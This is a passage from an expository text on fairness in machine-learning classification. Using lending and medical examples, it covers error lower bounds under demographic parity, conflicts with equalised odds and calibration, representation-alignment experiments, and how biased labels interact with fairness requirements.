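Let π₀ and π₁ be the two groups' base rates, and let e₀ and e₁ be their error rates, meaning the share of each group for whom the prediction is wrong. If a classifier satisfies parity, then

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

The proof has three steps:

1. Take one group a, and let q_a be its acceptance rate. The difference q_a − π_a equals the share of the group that the classifier wrongly accepts minus the share it wrongly rejects. The error rate e_a is the sum of those two shares, so |π_a − q_a| ≤ e_a. For example, if 50 per cent of a group would repay and the bank accepts 42 per cent, it must be wrong about at least 8 per cent.
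2. Under parity, both groups have the same acceptance rate q. The distance between the two base rates can't exceed the distance from π₀ to q plus the distance from q to π₁, so |π₀ − π₁| ≤ |π₀ − q| + |q − π₁|.
3. By step 1, the right-hand side is at most e₀ + e₁.

Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in their base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of half that difference or more. The lower bound on the sum is zero when the base rates are equal. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the label coincides with group membership. A classifier that accepts everybody then meets the bound exactly, because it makes no errors in one group and is wrong about everyone in the other.

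If parity holds only approximately, step 2 needs a third distance, the one between the two acceptance rates. That distance is the parity gap Δ, so

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁| − Δ

The parity gap of a classifier that uses a representation Z is at most the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z, so the same inequality holds with that distance in place of Δ. An upper bound on the parity gap of every classifier on Z therefore also gives a lower bound on their error. For example, if a producer proves that no classifier on Z can have a gap above 0.05, and the base rates are 0.50 and 0.30, then the two groups' error rates will add up to at least 0.15 for any classifier a bank trains on Z.

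### Who bears the errors

In the running example, a bank that knew exactly who would repay made 48 mistakes in each group when it accepted 42 per cent of both. Its error rates were 8 per cent in group 0 and 12 per cent in group 1, which add up to exactly the lower limit of 0.20.

Every common acceptance rate between 30 and 50 per cent also meets the limit, as long as the bank's only mistakes are refusals in group 0 and bad loans in group 1. The total number of mistakes varies, though, because the groups differ in size. At an acceptance rate of q it is

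600(0.5 − q) + 400(q − 0.3) = 180 − 200q

| Common acceptance rate | Repayers refused in group 0 | Defaulters accepted in group 1 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 120 (20%) | 0 | 120 |
| 40% | 60 (10%) | 40 (10%) | 100 |
| 42% | 48 (8%) | 48 (12%) | 96 |
| 50% | 0 | 80 (20%) | 80 |

A rate of 50 per cent gives the fewest errors overall, 80, and all of them fall on the smaller group. In general, the overall error rate under parity is lowest when all the errors fall on the smaller group, and it then equals that group's share of the population multiplied by the difference in base rates, here 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If group 1 made up 5 per cent of applicants, the overall error rate could be as low as 1 per cent even though one in five members of that group got the wrong decision. Zhao and Gordon add the two groups' error rates together because the overall rate can hide a high error rate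 in a minority.

A bank doesn't usually count its errors equally. Suppose a default costs it four times the profit on a repaid loan, as in one of Liu and colleagues' simulations. In units of that profit, accepting 50 per cent of each group costs the bank 80 × 4 = 320, while accepting 30 per cent costs it 120, so the bank would level down to 30 per cent. It prefers 30 per cent whenever a default costs more than 1.5 times the profit on a repaid loan, because group 0 is 1.5 times as large as group 1. A regulator who fixes only the parity gap should expect the bank to level down in such cases.

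Permitting a small gap in acceptance rates reduces the errors in proportion to the gap. With a gap of 0.05, the bank can accept 50 per cent of group 0 and 45 per cent of group 1, which reduces its errors from 80 to 60.

### What happened on the Adult data

Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on the Adult census data, with sex as A. The base rate for an income above $50,000 was 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, a difference of 0.197. They trained a neural network with three hidden layers to predict income, and an adversary that tried to recover sex from the last hidden layer. Then they raised the weight of the adversary in the loss. The last column below is the lower limit on the summed error, calculated from the base rates and each parity gap:

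| Adversary's weight | Parity gap | Overall error | Summed error | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.189 | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.169 |

As the theory predicts, the errors rise as the gap falls, but their sum stays well above the limit. Without an adversary, the network's summed error was 0.275, while the limit was almost zero. At the highest adversary weight, the summed error was still about twice the limit.

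The limit is also a poor guide to how much extra error parity causes, because it includes errors that a classifier would have made anyway. Between no adversary and a weight of 5, the limit rose by 0.157 but the summed error rose by only 0.020. The parity gap fell by 16 percentage points, while overall accuracy fell by less than one point. The last step, to a weight of 50, lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points but reduced the gap by less than half a point. Predicting a low income for everybody would have achieved perfect parity with an overall error of about 0.25, so the network at that weight had lost almost half of its advantage over a rule that ignores the data.

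An example shows why the first part of the gap is cheap to remove. Suppose the bank can't tell exactly who will repay, but knows each applicant's chance of repayment:

| Group | Applicants and their chance of repayment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 at 0.85, 200 at 0.55, 200 at 0.10 |
| 1 | 100 at 0.70, 100 at 0.40, 200 at 0.05 |

The base rates are still 0.50 and 0.30. A bank that accepts everyone whose chance is above 0.5 accepts 67 per cent of group 0 and 25 per cent of group 1, and should expect 220 errors. To narrow the gap with the fewest extra errors, it should first refuse the 200 people in group 0 whose chance is 0.55. Accepting one of them is wrong with probability 0.45 and refusing one is wrong with probability 0.55, so the 200 refusals add 20 expected errors. The bank can close the rest of the gap by accepting 33 of the people in group 1 whose chance is 0.40. Each adds 0.20 expected errors,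 or about 7 in total. Both acceptance rates are then 33 per cent. Closing this gap of 42 points adds about 27 expected errors, whereas the perfect predictor had to make at least 80 errors to close a gap of 20 points.

When base rates differ, parity reduces accuracy most for the best classifiers. A bank that improves its predictions will therefore lose more accuracy by meeting the same requirement. In *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), an early analysis, the loss also depends on how closely the label and the sensitive attribute align.

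### When aligned representations equalise error rates

Zhao and Gordon also have a positive result, about a criterion called accuracy parity, which requires the two groups to have the same error rate. Applied to a representation Z, it states that

|e₀ − e₁| ≤ n₀ + n₁ + d + m

Here n₀ and n₁ are the error rates of the best possible rule for each group, so they measure how unpredictable the labels are. The distance d is the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z. The last term, m, is how often the two groups' best rules disagree about the same person. If the labels are predictable and one rule is close to the best for both groups, a producer who brings d close to zero also brings the groups' error rates close together.

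These conditions can't all hold when base rates differ. Suppose Z has the same distribution in both groups and determines the label perfectly within each. The best rule for group 0 accepts 50 per cent of people and the best rule for group 1 accepts 30 per cent. Since both rules apply to the same distribution of Z, they must disagree about at least 20 per cent of people, so m is at least 0.20. By the argument from the three-step proof, n₀ + n₁ + d + m is at least |π₀ − π₁| for every representation. The result therefore can't guarantee that the error rates are closer together than the base rates.

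On Adult, the guarantee could therefore never have been better than 0.197. Alignment hardly changed the actual difference in error rates, which was 0.115 without an adversary and 0.112 at the highest adversary weight.

Parity and equal error rates can coexist. In the running example, accepting 40 per cent of each group gives both an error rate of 10 per cent. But the errors in group 0 are all refusals of people who would have repaid, while those in group 1 are all loans to people who will default. Equalised odds treats the two kinds of error separately, and parity conflicts with it.

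### Why parity conflicts with equalised odds and calibration

Under equalised odds, both groups have the same true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR). Subtracting one group's acceptance rate from the other's, using Asiaee and Aryan's equation, gives

q₀ − q₁ = (π₀ − π₁) · (TPR − FPR)

If a classifier has the same true-positive and false-positive rates in both groups, parity requires either that the base rates are equal or that the classifier accepts people who would repay and people who wouldn't at the same rate, which makes it useless. Bargh and colleagues reach this result and apply it to a hypothetical mortgage lender, where a third of experienced workers and a tenth of young workers repay on time. If the lender accepts 70 per cent of those who repay on time and 30 per cent of the rest in both groups, it accepts 43 per cent of experienced workers and 34 per cent of young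 ones. To reach parity at 30 per cent while still accepting 70 per cent of those who repay on time, it has to accept 10 per cent of the experienced workers who don't repay on time and 26 per cent of the young workers who don't.

The equation also helps in judging compromises. With base rates of 0.50 and 0.30, a classifier that satisfies equalised odds with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.10 has a parity gap of (0.50 − 0.30) × (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.12. The gap grows as the classifier improves, reaching 0.20 for a perfect classifier.

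Parity of scores is compatible with calibration in both groups only if their base rates are equal. If a score is calibrated within a group, people with a score of 0.7 repay 70 per cent of the time, and so on for every score, so the group's average score equals its base rate. Parity makes the average score the same in both groups. When the base rates differ, the scores must therefore be too high on average for one group or too low for the other, and the two groups' average signed errors differ by exactly |π₀ − π₁|.

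Something similar is true of yes-or-no decisions. Let q be the share of a group that is accepted, v the share of accepted people who repay, and w the share of rejected people who would have repaid. The group's base rate is then q·v + (1 − q)·w. Parity makes q the same in both groups, so if their base rates differ, v or w must differ too. In the running example, when the bank accepts 42 per cent of each group, everyone it accepts in group 0 repays, compared with 71 per cent of those it accepts in group 1. A loan officer who noticed this would have a reason to distrust acceptances in group 1, which is the kind of harm that Dwork and colleagues feared from parity.

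Choosing equalised odds instead does not restore calibration. Suppose that a score is twice as common among people who repay as among people who default, in both groups. In group 0, where the odds of repayment are even, someone with that score repays with probability 2/3. In group 1, where the odds are 3 to 7, the probability is only 46 per cent. Unless the predictor is perfect, the same score corresponds to different probabilities of repayment in the two groups. This conflict applies to scores, but a bank can sometimes use calibrated scores and still have equal error rates in its final decisions.

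### Seven prediction tasks with widened differences

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues measured these conflicts in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, using five tabular datasets (Adult, the Dutch census, American communities, Taiwanese credit records and COMPAS criminal-justice records) and two chest X-ray tasks. The X-ray tasks were to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), with sex as A.

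To see how the downside of parity depends on base rates, the researchers made four versions of each tabular dataset. One kept the original base rates, one had equal base rates, and two had wider gaps, made by removing half or three-quarters of the positive cases from the group with fewer of them. For the X-rays, they removed half of the positive cases among women. They then compared ordinary training with two versions of Fair Normalizing Flows, one for marginal alignment, which implies parity, and one for class-conditional alignment, which implies equalised odds. They did 1,860 training runs, with three random starting points for each setting.

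The table gives the average results after half the positive cases were removed. Each cell lists the results for ordinary training, marginal alignment and class-conditional alignment, in that order. The equalised-odds gap measures how much error rates differ between groups among people with the same label.

| Data | Difference in base rates | AUC | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
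| Adult | 0.25 | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.42 | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| Communities | 0.54 | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.30 | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
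| Edema | 0.10 | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.08 | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

The Dutch results show the conflict most clearly. Marginal alignment almost eliminated the parity gap, but the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.71 and the equalised-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31. With the original base rates, the AUC was also 0.71 and the equalised-odds gap was 0.27, so the widened difference in base rates does not account for the conflict.

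Calibration worsened by about as much as we would expect from the argument from averages. After marginal alignment on the Dutch data, women's scores were too high by 0.22 on average and men's were too low by 0.22. These errors add up to 0.44, close to the 0.42 difference in base rates. The errors totaled 0.55 on the communities data, where base rates differed by 0.54, and 0.10 on the edema data, where base rates also differed by 0.10.

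The three exceptions are COMPAS and the two X-ray tasks, where marginal alignment reduced both gaps. The equation for equalised odds suggests why. On edema, the base rates differed by 0.10, so a perfect classifier would have had a parity gap of 0.10, but the ordinary network's gap was 0.15. The network exaggerated the difference between the sexes, and reducing that exaggeration made its error rates more equal. The benefit did not last as alignment became stronger. Between the medium and strongest settings, the parity gap on edema fell from 0.07 to 0.01, but the equalised-odds gap rose from 0.02 to 0.05. Cardiomegaly followed the same pattern. So even if a producer finds that alignment improves both criteria, stronger alignment may not help further.

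Much of the lost accuracy on the Dutch data came from the method of reaching parity. When Parikh and colleagues aligned only the final score instead of the whole representation, the parity gap was again about 0.01, but the AUC was 0.81 instead of 0.71. The damage to equalised odds and calibration was nearly the same. About half of the fall in AUC was thus the price of a representation that every later classifier could use, and the other half was the price of parity itself. ("Enforcing parity on the decision instead of the representation" compares these approaches.)

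None of their 2,040 evaluations had a summed error below the lower limit. The theorem is arithmetic and holds in any dataset, so this result is reassuring about their code but isn't evidence for the theorem. The limit was again loose. On the Dutch data with the original base rates, the summed error under marginal alignment was 0.70, and the limit was about 0.29.

### How far to trust these results

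No method removed all the information about A. After alignment, the best probe had an AUC of 0.52 to 0.58 on the tabular data and above 0.60 on the X-rays, compared with 0.98 for the ordinary X-ray networks. The results therefore apply to approximate alignment, and another classifier trained on the same X-ray representations could have a larger parity gap.

Adversarial training removed hardly any information about sex from the X-ray representations. Probes still recovered sex with an AUC of about 0.95, even though the classifiers' parity gaps were only 0.07 and 0.05. In a smaller study of 51 settings on edema, with a single training run each, LFR and LEACE left sex recoverable. Some settings of MMD and Obliviator came close to hiding it, but diagnosis got worse. With Obliviator, the AUC for edema fell from 0.84 to about 0.75.

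The equalised-odds figures also depend on the threshold. The researchers chose thresholds that balanced true and false positives. On Adult, the marginally aligned classifier had an equalised-odds gap of 0.40 at the chosen threshold but only 0.06 at the standard threshold of 0.5, because at 0.5 it predicted a high income for very few people of either sex. On the Dutch data, the gap was large at both thresholds (0.31 and 0.22).

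A more serious problem is that the paper's appendix and main results disagree about class-conditional alignment on the tabular datasets. On Adult, the individual runs in the appendix have equalised-odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48, while the gap in the main results is 0.08. The appendix gaps are also much larger for Taiwan credit and COMPAS. For marginal alignment, the two sets of figures agree. The evidence that parity damages equalised odds is therefore stronger than the evidence that class-conditional alignment repairs it, except on the X-rays, where the results are consistent.

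In the earlier test with changed base rates, the researchers trained on data with equal base rates, then removed three-quarters of one group's positive cases from the test data. Under marginal alignment, the parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. Under class-conditional alignment, it rose from 0.01 to 0.32, although the equalised-odds gap stayed small (0.05 before the change and 0.03 after). So marginal alignment no longer guaranteed parity, but it still left the smaller parity gap.

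Parikh and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to prefer marginal to class-conditional alignment, and that producers should generally avoid marginal alignment unless base rates are nearly equal. This is convincing for diagnosis, since men almost never get breast cancer and nobody would want a test that found it equally often in both sexes. It is less convincing for someone who requires parity because the outcome is a good to share out, since class-conditional alignment left a parity gap of 0.27 on the Dutch data. Class-conditional alignment can also mislead doctors. If the patients in one group who have a disease tend to have it more severely, the alignment must hide this, and a doctor who reads the representation will underestimate how ill some of them are.

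### Estimating the trade-off before training an encoder

Before building anything, a producer can estimate how much requiring parity will reduce accuracy. If even the best possible classifier is too inaccurate at the required parity gap, no encoder will make the predictions accurate enough. The encoder is causing the extra loss if the best possible classifier is much more accurate than the producer's encoder allows.

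The calculation needs only each person's group and estimated chance of having Y = 1. It generalises the example above, in which the bank refused people at 0.55 before it accepted people at 0.40. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use the fact that the best classifier for a given parity gap accepts people above these thresholds:

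½ + λ / (2p) in the group with the higher acceptance rate

½ − λ / (2p) in the other group

Here p is the group's share of the population, and λ is the increase in the overall error rate allowed for each unit reduction in the parity gap. The smaller group's threshold moves further because changing its acceptance rate by one point affects fewer people. In the example, group 0's threshold reaches 0.55 when λ is 0.06, and group 1's reaches 0.40 when λ is 0.08, which is why the refusals came first.

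The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect a sample of people with their groups and estimated chances, and split it in two.
2. Use the first half to estimate each group's share of the population, and calculate the thresholds for some value of λ.
3. Apply the thresholds to the second half. Each accepted person with chance c adds 1 − c to the expected errors, and each rejected person adds c. The difference between the acceptance rates is the parity gap.
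4. Repeat with other values of λ, narrowing the range by half each time, until the gap is as small as required. The necessary λ is never larger than the larger group's share of the population.

Sharma and colleagues tested this on artificial data, on photographs that several people had labelled, and on Adult, where they estimated the probabilities with logistic regression. In nearly every case, the estimated curve had lower error at each parity gap than three methods for training or adjusting fair classifiers, and it varied least between runs. The Adult result depends on how well logistic regression predicts income. If a stronger model could predict it better, the true curve would lie below the estimated one.

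These curves describe classifiers that may use A, but they also apply to representations built for one task. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) proves that some representation satisfies parity and still allows the same accuracy as the best fair classifier. One such representation is that classifier's yes-or-no decision alone, which may be useless for any other task. The curves therefore show the accuracy lost to parity for one known label, and a representation meant for several tasks will usually lose more.

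Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024), in *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*, calculate the curve for representations directly. They prove that the search for the best representation can be limited to those in which each value of Z comes from at most one kind of person in each group. They also show that the only relevant difference between people in a group is their chance of having Y = 1. Their method, MIFPO, trains a calibrated classifier for each group, sorts the group's members into bins by predicted chance, and searches for the best way to match the bins across groups. At exact parity this is a linear program, which standard software can solve.

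On data about health, crime and law students, Fair Normalizing Flows had higher errors than the calculated optimum and couldn't reach the full range of parity gaps. On the law data, where the two groups had similar distributions of predicted chances, the tradeoff curve was almost flat, so parity added almost no error.

The two methods disagree when applied to the same data. Sharma and colleagues found that MIFPO nearly always gave a lower curve than theirs and varied more between runs. They argue that MIFPO calculates a different lower limit, one that real classifiers may never approach. But for a single yes-or-no label, the two curves should coincide in theory, because a released decision is a representation whose total variation distance between groups equals the decision's parity gap. The disagreement may therefore come from the binning or from estimation errors. MIFPO's solver is also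 guaranteed to find the best solution only at exact parity. Until someone resolves this, a producer should treat a small distance from either curve as inconclusive.

*Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) trains one model to trace the whole trade-off curve between accuracy and fairness, instead of a new model for each point. It then puts confidence intervals around the curve to allow for error from the limited sample and from the model itself. An auditor can use these intervals to check whether a bank's classifier is worse than it needs to be. If the classifier falls outside them, the cause is probably inefficiency rather than chance.

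The amount of data matters most for small groups. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) study how far an estimate from limited data can fall short of the true curve in the worst case. They find that limited data affects the groups unequally, and work out how to divide a fixed number of observations between them. A producer who can collect more records should therefore decide which group to collect them from before estimating the curve.

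## What parity costs or repairs when labels are worse for one group

The lower limit on errors under demographic parity is calculated by comparing predictions with the labels recorded in the data, but a decision-maker wants to know the true labels. If the records are less accurate for one group, parity can appear to increase errors when it doesn't, or appear satisfactory while one group suffers most of the mistakes.

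Four faults have different consequences. In the table, the true base rate in group 1 is always 40 per cent.

| Fault in group 1's data | Example | Recorded base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Positives appear as negatives | Loan officers write down half of the repayers as defaulters | 20% |
| Positives are missing | Half of the repayers do not appear in the data | 25% |
| The label stands for something else | A hospital uses high spending as a sign of need, but spends heavily on only three-quarters of the patients in need | 30% |
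| Labels are noisier | One label in ten is wrong, in either direction | 42% |

Features can be noisier too, which leaves the recorded base rate unchanged but makes predictions worse.

### Repayers whom the bank records as defaulters

Suppose groups 0 and 1 each have 1,000 applicants, 400 with good credit histories and 600 with poor ones. Everyone with a good history repays and nobody else does, so the true base rate is 0.40 in both groups. Loan officers record group 0's outcomes correctly but record 200 of group 1's 400 repayers as defaulters, without regard to anything in the applications. The recorded base rates are then 0.40 for group 0 and 0.20 for group 1.

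A bank that accepts everyone with a good history satisfies parity and makes no errors against the true labels. Against the recorded labels, it makes no errors in group 0 and 200 in group 1, so the two error rates add up to 0.20, which is the lower limit.

This depends on the officers' mistakes being unrelated to the applications. If a share ν of the repayers is mislabelled at random, every applicant's recorded chance of repayment is 1 − ν times the true chance. Applicants within the group keep the same order, so the top 40 per cent by recorded chance are also the top 40 per cent by true chance.

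Now suppose that the officers mislabel only the renters, and that 200 of group 1's repayers rent. In the records, renters with good histories look the same as people with poor histories. A bank that has to accept 400 people from group 1 takes the 200 repayers who own their homes and has no reason to prefer any of the other 800. If it picks 200 of those at random, it can expect 50 of them to repay. The recorded error in group 1 is still 0.20, but the true error is 0.30, because the bank makes 150 bad loans and refuses 150 repayers.

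### The same records when the difference is real

Suppose instead that the officers make no mistakes, and that only half of the people in group 1 with good histories repay, perhaps because their employers lay off more staff. The records are identical and still show 400 people with good histories, 200 of whom repaid, and 600 with poor histories, none of whom did.

| | Officers mislabel group 1 | The difference is real |
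|---|---|---|
| Recorded base rates | 0.40 and 0.20 | 0.40 and 0.20 |
| True base rates | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.20 |
| Bad loans if the bank accepts 40% of each group | 0 | 200 |
| Repayers refused if the bank accepts nobody from group 1 | 400 | 200 |

The bank cannot tell from these records which column describes its situation, because every combination of history, group and recorded label is equally common in both.

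However, data can sometimes rule out random mislabelling as the only cause of a gap between groups. If officers mislabel half of the repayers at random, no kind of applicant in group 1 can have a recorded repayment rate above 50 per cent. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a test. A group's true base rate can be at most its recorded base rate divided by the highest recorded rate for any kind of member. A matching calculation with the unfavourable labels gives a lower limit. If the two groups' ranges do not overlap, random mislabelling of groups with equal true base rates cannot have produced the data.

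In the lending example, the range for group 0 is the single value 0.40, and the range for group 1 runs from 0.20 to 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. Both ranges include 0.40, so mislabelling remains a possible explanation. If the records had shown that some kind of applicant in group 1 always repaid, the upper limit for group 1 would have been 0.20, and mislabelling could not have been the explanation.

Two small datasets in the paper show that a successful test settles little. In one, the recorded rates are 56 per cent for men and 44 per cent for women, and the two groups could share any true rate from one-third to two-thirds. In the other, the true rate would have to be 71 per cent for men and at most 41 per cent for women, so the groups cannot have equal true rates. But the women's recorded rate is two-thirds of the men's at every level of education. This could happen if men and women with the same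 degree were equally qualified and a third of the qualified women had the wrong label. The true rates would then be 71 and 41 per cent, and a decision-maker who enforced parity would overcorrect.

The test also requires knowing the exact recorded rate for every kind of person, and it assumes that mistakes are unrelated to a person's features.

### When a fairness requirement recovers the best classifier

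Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked when a fairness requirement can undo such faults. They assume that the best possible classifier accepts the same share of each group, and that the true label differs from its prediction with the same probability η for everyone, so the true base rates are equal. They defend the assumption of equal base rates with evidence that arrest rates for some crimes differ greatly between groups that commit them about equally often.

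Only group 1's data are faulty. A share β₊ of its positives and a share β₋ of its negatives remain in the data, and a share ν of the remaining positives then appear as negatives. Training picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the faulty data among those that meet the fairness requirement on the same data. With equal opportunity (equal true-positive rates) as the requirement, and r as group 1's share of the population, training finds the best classifier if

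(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

Training produces a classifier that rejects everybody if the first condition fails, and one that accepts everybody if the second fails. Both conditions hold whenever group 1 is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one-third, however severe the faults are.

When mislabelling is the only fault, the second condition always holds and the first simplifies to

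2rν(1 − η) < 1 − 2η

Suppose the groups are equally large, η is 0.1 and half of group 1's positives have the wrong label. The left side is 0.45 and the right side 0.80, so training succeeds, though it would fail without a fairness requirement. Of the people in group 1 whom the best classifier accepts, 90 per cent are truly positive but only 45 per cent are labelled positive, so an ordinary classifier would reject them all. Under equal opportunity, rejecting them means also rejecting the corresponding people in group 0, 90 per cent of whom are labelled positive, which would add too many errors.

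Equal opportunity works for both faults because each removes positives at random. The remaining positives are a representative sample, so the data give the correct true-positive rate for the best classifier.

### Why parity succeeds in fewer cases

Requiring demographic parity can rule out the best classifier when positives from one group are missing from the data. In Blum and Stangl's example, half of each group is positive and the best classifier makes no errors, but half of group 1's positives are missing from the data. With 1,000 people in each group, the data contain 250 positives and 500 negatives from group 1. The best classifier accepts half of group 0 but a third of group 1's data, so it violates parity on the data.

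If training keeps group 0's acceptance rate at 50 per cent, parity requires accepting 375 of the 750 people in group 1's data, including 125 negatives. When the full population applies, the bank accepts 625 people from group 1 and 500 from group 0. The parity gap is zero in the data but 0.125 in the full population, in favour of the group that the fault had disadvantaged. A data producer would have the same problem with an encoder that aligned the groups on these data.

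Blum and Stangl also claim, without proof, that parity has similar limitations when labels are wrong. This appears to be mistaken. Changing labels doesn't add people to the data or remove them, so the best classifier accepts the same share of each group as it did before the change and still satisfies parity. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) derive exact conditions for parity. When mislabelling is the only bias, these conditions reduce to the same inequality as for equal opportunity.

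Their theorem would also allow parity to succeed in the example with missing positives, but its derivation calculates acceptance rates on each group's original mix of features, as though the missing people were still there. It therefore does not refute Blum and Stangl's counterexample, though it suggests measuring parity on a complete sample of applicants as a remedy.

| Requirement or method | Some positives appear as negatives | Some positives are missing |
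|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Can succeed | Fails |
| Equal opportunity | Can succeed | Can succeed |
| Equalised odds | Fails | Can succeed |
| Reweighting group 1's positives | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Equalised odds also compares false-positive rates, so enforcing it on wrong labels can rule out the perfect predictor. In the lending example, a bank that accepts exactly the true repayers has a recorded false-positive rate of zero in group 0. In group 1 the rate is 200 / 800 = 25 per cent, because the 800 recorded defaulters include 200 repayers.

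Class-conditional alignment has the same defect. To make the two groups' recorded defaulters look alike without losing information about group 1, an encoder must give a quarter of group 0's real defaulters the code for a good history. A bank that accepts everyone with that code then lends to 550 people in group 0, of whom 150 default, and to 400 people in group 1. The previous section's advice to prefer class-conditional alignment therefore depends on trustworthy labels.

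In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) reach a similar conclusion with a model of a firm that sets a threshold for each group. If past decision-makers mislabelled qualified members of the disadvantaged group, rules trained to satisfy parity or equal opportunity on the recorded labels still satisfy that requirement on the true labels, while rules trained for equalised odds do not. The firm's thresholds may still not be the best ones. Without a fairness requirement, mistakes in one group's labels don't change decisions about the other group. A requirement links the two thresholds, so the mistakes can affect both groups, and the firm has more reason to correct them.

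Parity has an advantage over equal opportunity when the records favour group 0. Suppose officers record some of group 0's defaulters as repayers. The recorded repayers in group 0 are then no longer a fair sample of its true repayers, so the group's measured true-positive rate is wrong, but its acceptance rate is still correct.

Reweighting is the most direct method in the table. The analyst gives group 1's recorded positives extra weight until their ratio to recorded negatives matches group 0's. In the lending example, each recorded repayer in group 1 counts as 2.67 people, since (0.40 / 0.60) / (0.20 / 0.80) = 2.67. Among applicants with good histories, the 200 recorded repayers then outweigh the 200 recorded defaulters, so the trained model accepts all 400.

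Reweighting can fail when a group's data has both wrong labels and missing examples. Blum and Stangl describe a group in which a quarter of the people are positive, half of the positives are labeled negative, and two-thirds of the negatives are missing. The recorded base rate is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing and the positives remain mislabeled. The published version of *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2020) adds that requiring calibration can do worse than ordinary training when positives are missing.

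### Tests with simulated faults

The theorems assume unlimited data and mistakes that follow a simple pattern, but experiments can show how well their conclusions hold with limited data. In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick and colleagues generated artificial data in which the groups had equal base rates, then added increasing amounts of mislabelling or selective omission. They trained several models on the damaged data and tested them on both damaged and undamaged data. On the undamaged data, fairness and predictive performance rose together, so the usual trade-off between them came from testing on faulty labels.

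With selective omission, however, most of the models trained for fairness went wrong. Favier and colleagues explain that these models overcorrected by reaching a parity gap of zero on the damaged data, where even the correct model has a gap above zero. The exception was a model that measured its parity gap on a separate, undamaged sample without labels. Its performance stayed constant as the omissions increased.

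This helps a data producer because marginal alignment needs no labels either. If the producer can get a complete sample of applicants, it can align the groups on that sample and use the labelled records only to decide what information to keep.

Wick and colleagues' results for the ordinary model also show why accuracy on the recorded labels is a poor check on whether those labels are correct. As mislabelling increased, the model's performance on the mislabelled test data fell at first and then rose, because once nearly all of one group had the unfavourable label, group membership alone predicted the recorded labels well.

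Favier and colleagues ran a similar experiment that included LFR, the prototype method of 2013. They generated data with equal base rates, added the two faults (mislabelling and omission), trained each method on the result and tested it on the original data. They repeated this ten times. A classifier trained against an adversary did best under mislabelling but poorly under omission. LFR showed the same pattern of disparities to a lesser degree, and its predictions were poor under both faults. LFR is sensitive to its settings, so tuning may explain part of this. Reweighting also did worse under omission than theory predicts, which Favier and colleagues couldn't fully explain.

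The amount of data also matters. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) simulated Blum and Stangl's setting with missing positives, where imposing equalised odds should succeed. Even simple regression models needed a considerable amount of training data for it to do so. With smaller datasets and mild or moderate omission of positives, imposing equalised odds worked no better than ordinary training.

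Experiments that deliberately corrupt real datasets are less encouraging than the theory. In *On Comparing Fair classifiers under Data Bias*, the accuracy and fairness of many standard fair classifiers fell severely as the Adult, German credit, bank marketing and COMPAS datasets were corrupted further. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), mislabelling harmed fairness considerably more than underrepresenting the disadvantaged group did, mostly by lowering that group's true-positive rate. Even with weak mislabelling, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data gave more equal true-positive rates than including it.

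Such tests share a weakness because the researchers choose the fault in the labels. *ABCFair* (2024) avoids this with a dataset on school performance that has both a biased and an unbiased label for each student. When methods were trained on the biased labels, increasing fairness lowered accuracy on those labels but raised it on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels also did worse on the unbiased ones, so a producer who picks an encoder from the usual curve of accuracy against fairness may pick the wrong one. This is only one dataset, so the results don't show how common such faults are elsewhere.

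There is little evidence for representations in particular. When Jones and colleagues changed the labels of one group's medical images, their adversarial encoder did no better than a model trained the ordinary way.

### A label that measures something else

The best-known case of a misleading label comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm that assigned each patient a risk level. Black patients were on average sicker than white patients at the same risk level. Favier and colleagues explain that the algorithm used health costs as a proxy for health needs, and that less money had historically been spent on black patients than on white patients with the same needs.

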